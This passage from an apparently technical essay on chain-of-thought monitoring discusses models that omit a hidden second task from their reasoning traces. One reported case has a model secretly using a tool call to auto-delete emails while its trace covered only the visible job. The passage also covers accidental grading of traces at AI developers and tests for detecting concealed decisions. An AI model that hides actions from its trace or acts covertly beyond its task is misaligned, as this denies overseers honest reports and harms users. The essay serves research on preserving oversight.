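The fall from 0.94 to 0.68 is the more worrying, because nobody had told the model to hide anything. It completed the second task but often left it out of the trace. Persona training also made the traces shorter, but the difference remained among traces of similar length. A larger model, Kimi-K2.6, did the same in some tasks with tools. In one, it secretly used a tool call to have emails deleted automatically, while its trace covered only the visible job.

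The damage was smaller on hard tasks. The trained model scored 0.16 below the original on physics questions it could solve without a trace, and 0.07 below on those where it needed one. This matches Korbak and colleagues' two reasons for trusting traces, which are the need to think aloud and the habit of doing so. The training weakened the habit more, and an announcement that the model has already decided depends entirely on the habit.

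The result also matters for how a developer would start the training, because teaching a model to make its first announcements would again mean fine-tuning on rewritten traces. The side effect may not appear this time, since the content is very different and the inserted sentences disclose something. But Yong and colleagues don't know why persona training had that effect, so a developer should run a secret-task test before and after this stage.

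Control over the trace can also help the overseer. When Yong and colleagues instructed the trained model to write out any hidden objective or outside influence, its score mostly recovered, and on one set of questions with misleading cues it exceeded the original model's. A prompt like this is easy to try before any announcement training, although reasoning models ignored similar prompts about confidence from Gani and colleagues.

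### Phrases left over from training

An announcement can lose its meaning even when training puts no pressure on the model to conceal anything. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever appears in successful rollouts, whether or not it contributed to the success, so it may never remove an announcement that no longer indicates whether the model has decided.

A group of eight rollouts for one question, with no reward for announcements, might include three that contain the words "I have settled on". All three are right, perhaps because the model sounds sure when it has found a good approach. Two of the other five are right. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. The rollouts with the phrase therefore average 0.77, and those without it −0.46. Training makes the phrase more common, although the phrase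 did nothing to produce the right answers.

Later in training, the model gets the question right every time. Every advantage is then zero, so there is no pressure to remove the phrase. At first the phrase accompanied a real state of the model, but now it can appear in any trace, including those where the model is still undecided. Researchers sometimes call such text vestigial, after organs that a species keeps but no longer uses.

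The loan experiment by Arditi, Li and colleagues fits this account. Arditi later made a trained model decide without writing a trace, and it still followed the nationality rule most of the time. So the traces had become largely unnecessary for the decision, but training had not removed them.

A bonus for announcements would make the phrase stop matching the model's state sooner, because the phrase would earn reward directly. A length penalty would counteract this, but it would also remove true announcements that happen to be long. It would be better to penalise false announcements throughout training, so that the phrase still has to match the model's state after the questions have become easy.

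### Developers' policies and accidents

The clearest public rule is OpenAI's commitment, restated in its article on control, not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the traces of its frontier reasoning models. Rewarding a model for announcing in its trace that it has already decided would break this rule, even though the aim is disclosure, but rewarding a confession made after the answer would not.

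Google DeepMind seems more open to trace rewards. Shah and Farquhar, who write for its safety team, call the trace "a very useful tool that is worth preserving" and see a tentative consensus on this in the industry. But their team also published the framework for deciding when trace rewards are safe. Under that framework, an announcement reward could be acceptable on maths but not on tasks where a grader punishes early decisions. The team is also preparing for a time when traces are no longer informative.

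Rules about rewards don't cover every threat to the trace. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses “recurrent depth”?* (September 2026) described criticism of OpenAI for an architecture that repeats part of its computation without writing it out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving trace monitoring was a core goal, and he and his colleagues said they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. OpenAI's system card for Astra reported lower monitorability than in earlier models. The company no longer relies on traces alone, and its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes on activations as the first layer of its internal monitoring.

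Companies have also broken their own rules by accident, usually by showing the trace to a grader that should see only the output. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) describes three cases at Anthropic. In the largest, a technical error exposed the traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In the third case, which involved Opus 4, Anthropic had apparently not decided whether it wanted to avoid training with exposed traces. Redwood, an independent AI safety group, adds that Anthropic didn't rely much on traces in its risk reports, so protecting them had not been a top priority.

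OpenAI found similar mistakes when it built a system to scan its past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that the mistakes did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories. The rewards hardly depended on whether the grader could see the trace, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found the score unaffected.

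The reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had raised. The remaining concern is about effects the score might miss. For example, a model might mention a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected traces and receive a lower reward only for those. It could learn to omit such goals while its other traces, and therefore the score, stayed the same. The training runs are so large that even this weak pressure might be enough. OpenAI tested various amounts of pressure in separate experiments and saw no substantial change in the properties it measured, but rare admissions might respond differently.

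Announcements of embarrassing decisions would probably be rare too, so a developer who tracked only the average disclosure gap might not notice if they disappeared. They could disappear if, for instance, a grader elsewhere in training penalised a few of them.

Redwood Research suggests testing for such leaks by changing only the trace in finished rollouts and checking whether the reward changes. For announcement training, the developer could insert or delete "I have settled on B" and rerun every grader except the one for announcements. If any score changed, training would be rewarding or penalising disclosure in a way nobody had planned. Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have set up a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty graders in a couple of person-weeks.

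### Telling reports from phrases

After training, a developer would need to tell whether the model reports its decisions, has only learned a phrase, or discloses only harmless decisions. The table gives the expected results of three checks.

| Check | Reports its decisions | Has learned a phrase | Discloses only harmless decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the commitment point by a method that training did not use | The gap stays small | The gap widens | The gap stays small on harmless questions |
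| Hold back the deciding fact until late in the trace | Announces after the fact arrives | Often announces before it | Announces after the fact arrives |
| Plant a shortcut that the developer would punish | Announces the decision, or does not use the shortcut | Announces at the usual place | Uses the shortcut and stays silent |

A second measure helps only if it can catch failures that the first one misses. If the reward forced answers at 25% and 50% of the trace, the tester should also cut at other points, as Zhou and Tao did, because the model may have learned to delay its answer until just after the trained positions. Zhou and Tao treat such checks as ways to explain a failure, not as proof of good behaviour. The tester also has to confirm that the detector works at the position where training uses it. Zhou and Tao's misplaced probe had passed its test at the end of the program, but training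 read it after an added question about truthfulness.

For the second check, the tester needs traces in which the model cannot have decided yet. In a version of the car-park task, the model might have to recommend the cheapest firm and look up the prices with a tool partway through. If the tester shuffles the prices between runs, nothing before the lookup determines the answer, and any earlier "I have settled on B" is false. If 100 traces contain no such announcements, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. The set should also include files in which an early page settles the answer, because otherwise a model could pass by always waiting for the tool before announcing a decision.

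Detecting use of the planted shortcut requires a behavioural test that ignores the trace. Zhou and Tao used hidden programming tests for this. In the car park example, the tester can change which firm the head teacher prefers. If the recommendation follows the preference from B to C, the email determined it, whatever the trace contains. The tester then measures what share of these recommendations came with an early announcement and compares it with the share on questions where an early decision is innocent.

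All of this needs several training runs with an announcement reward and several without it, and three of each are too few for a firm comparison. Even if all three with the reward passed every check and all three without it failed, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.1, as Zhou and Tao point out for their own design. With four of each, the same split would give 0.03.
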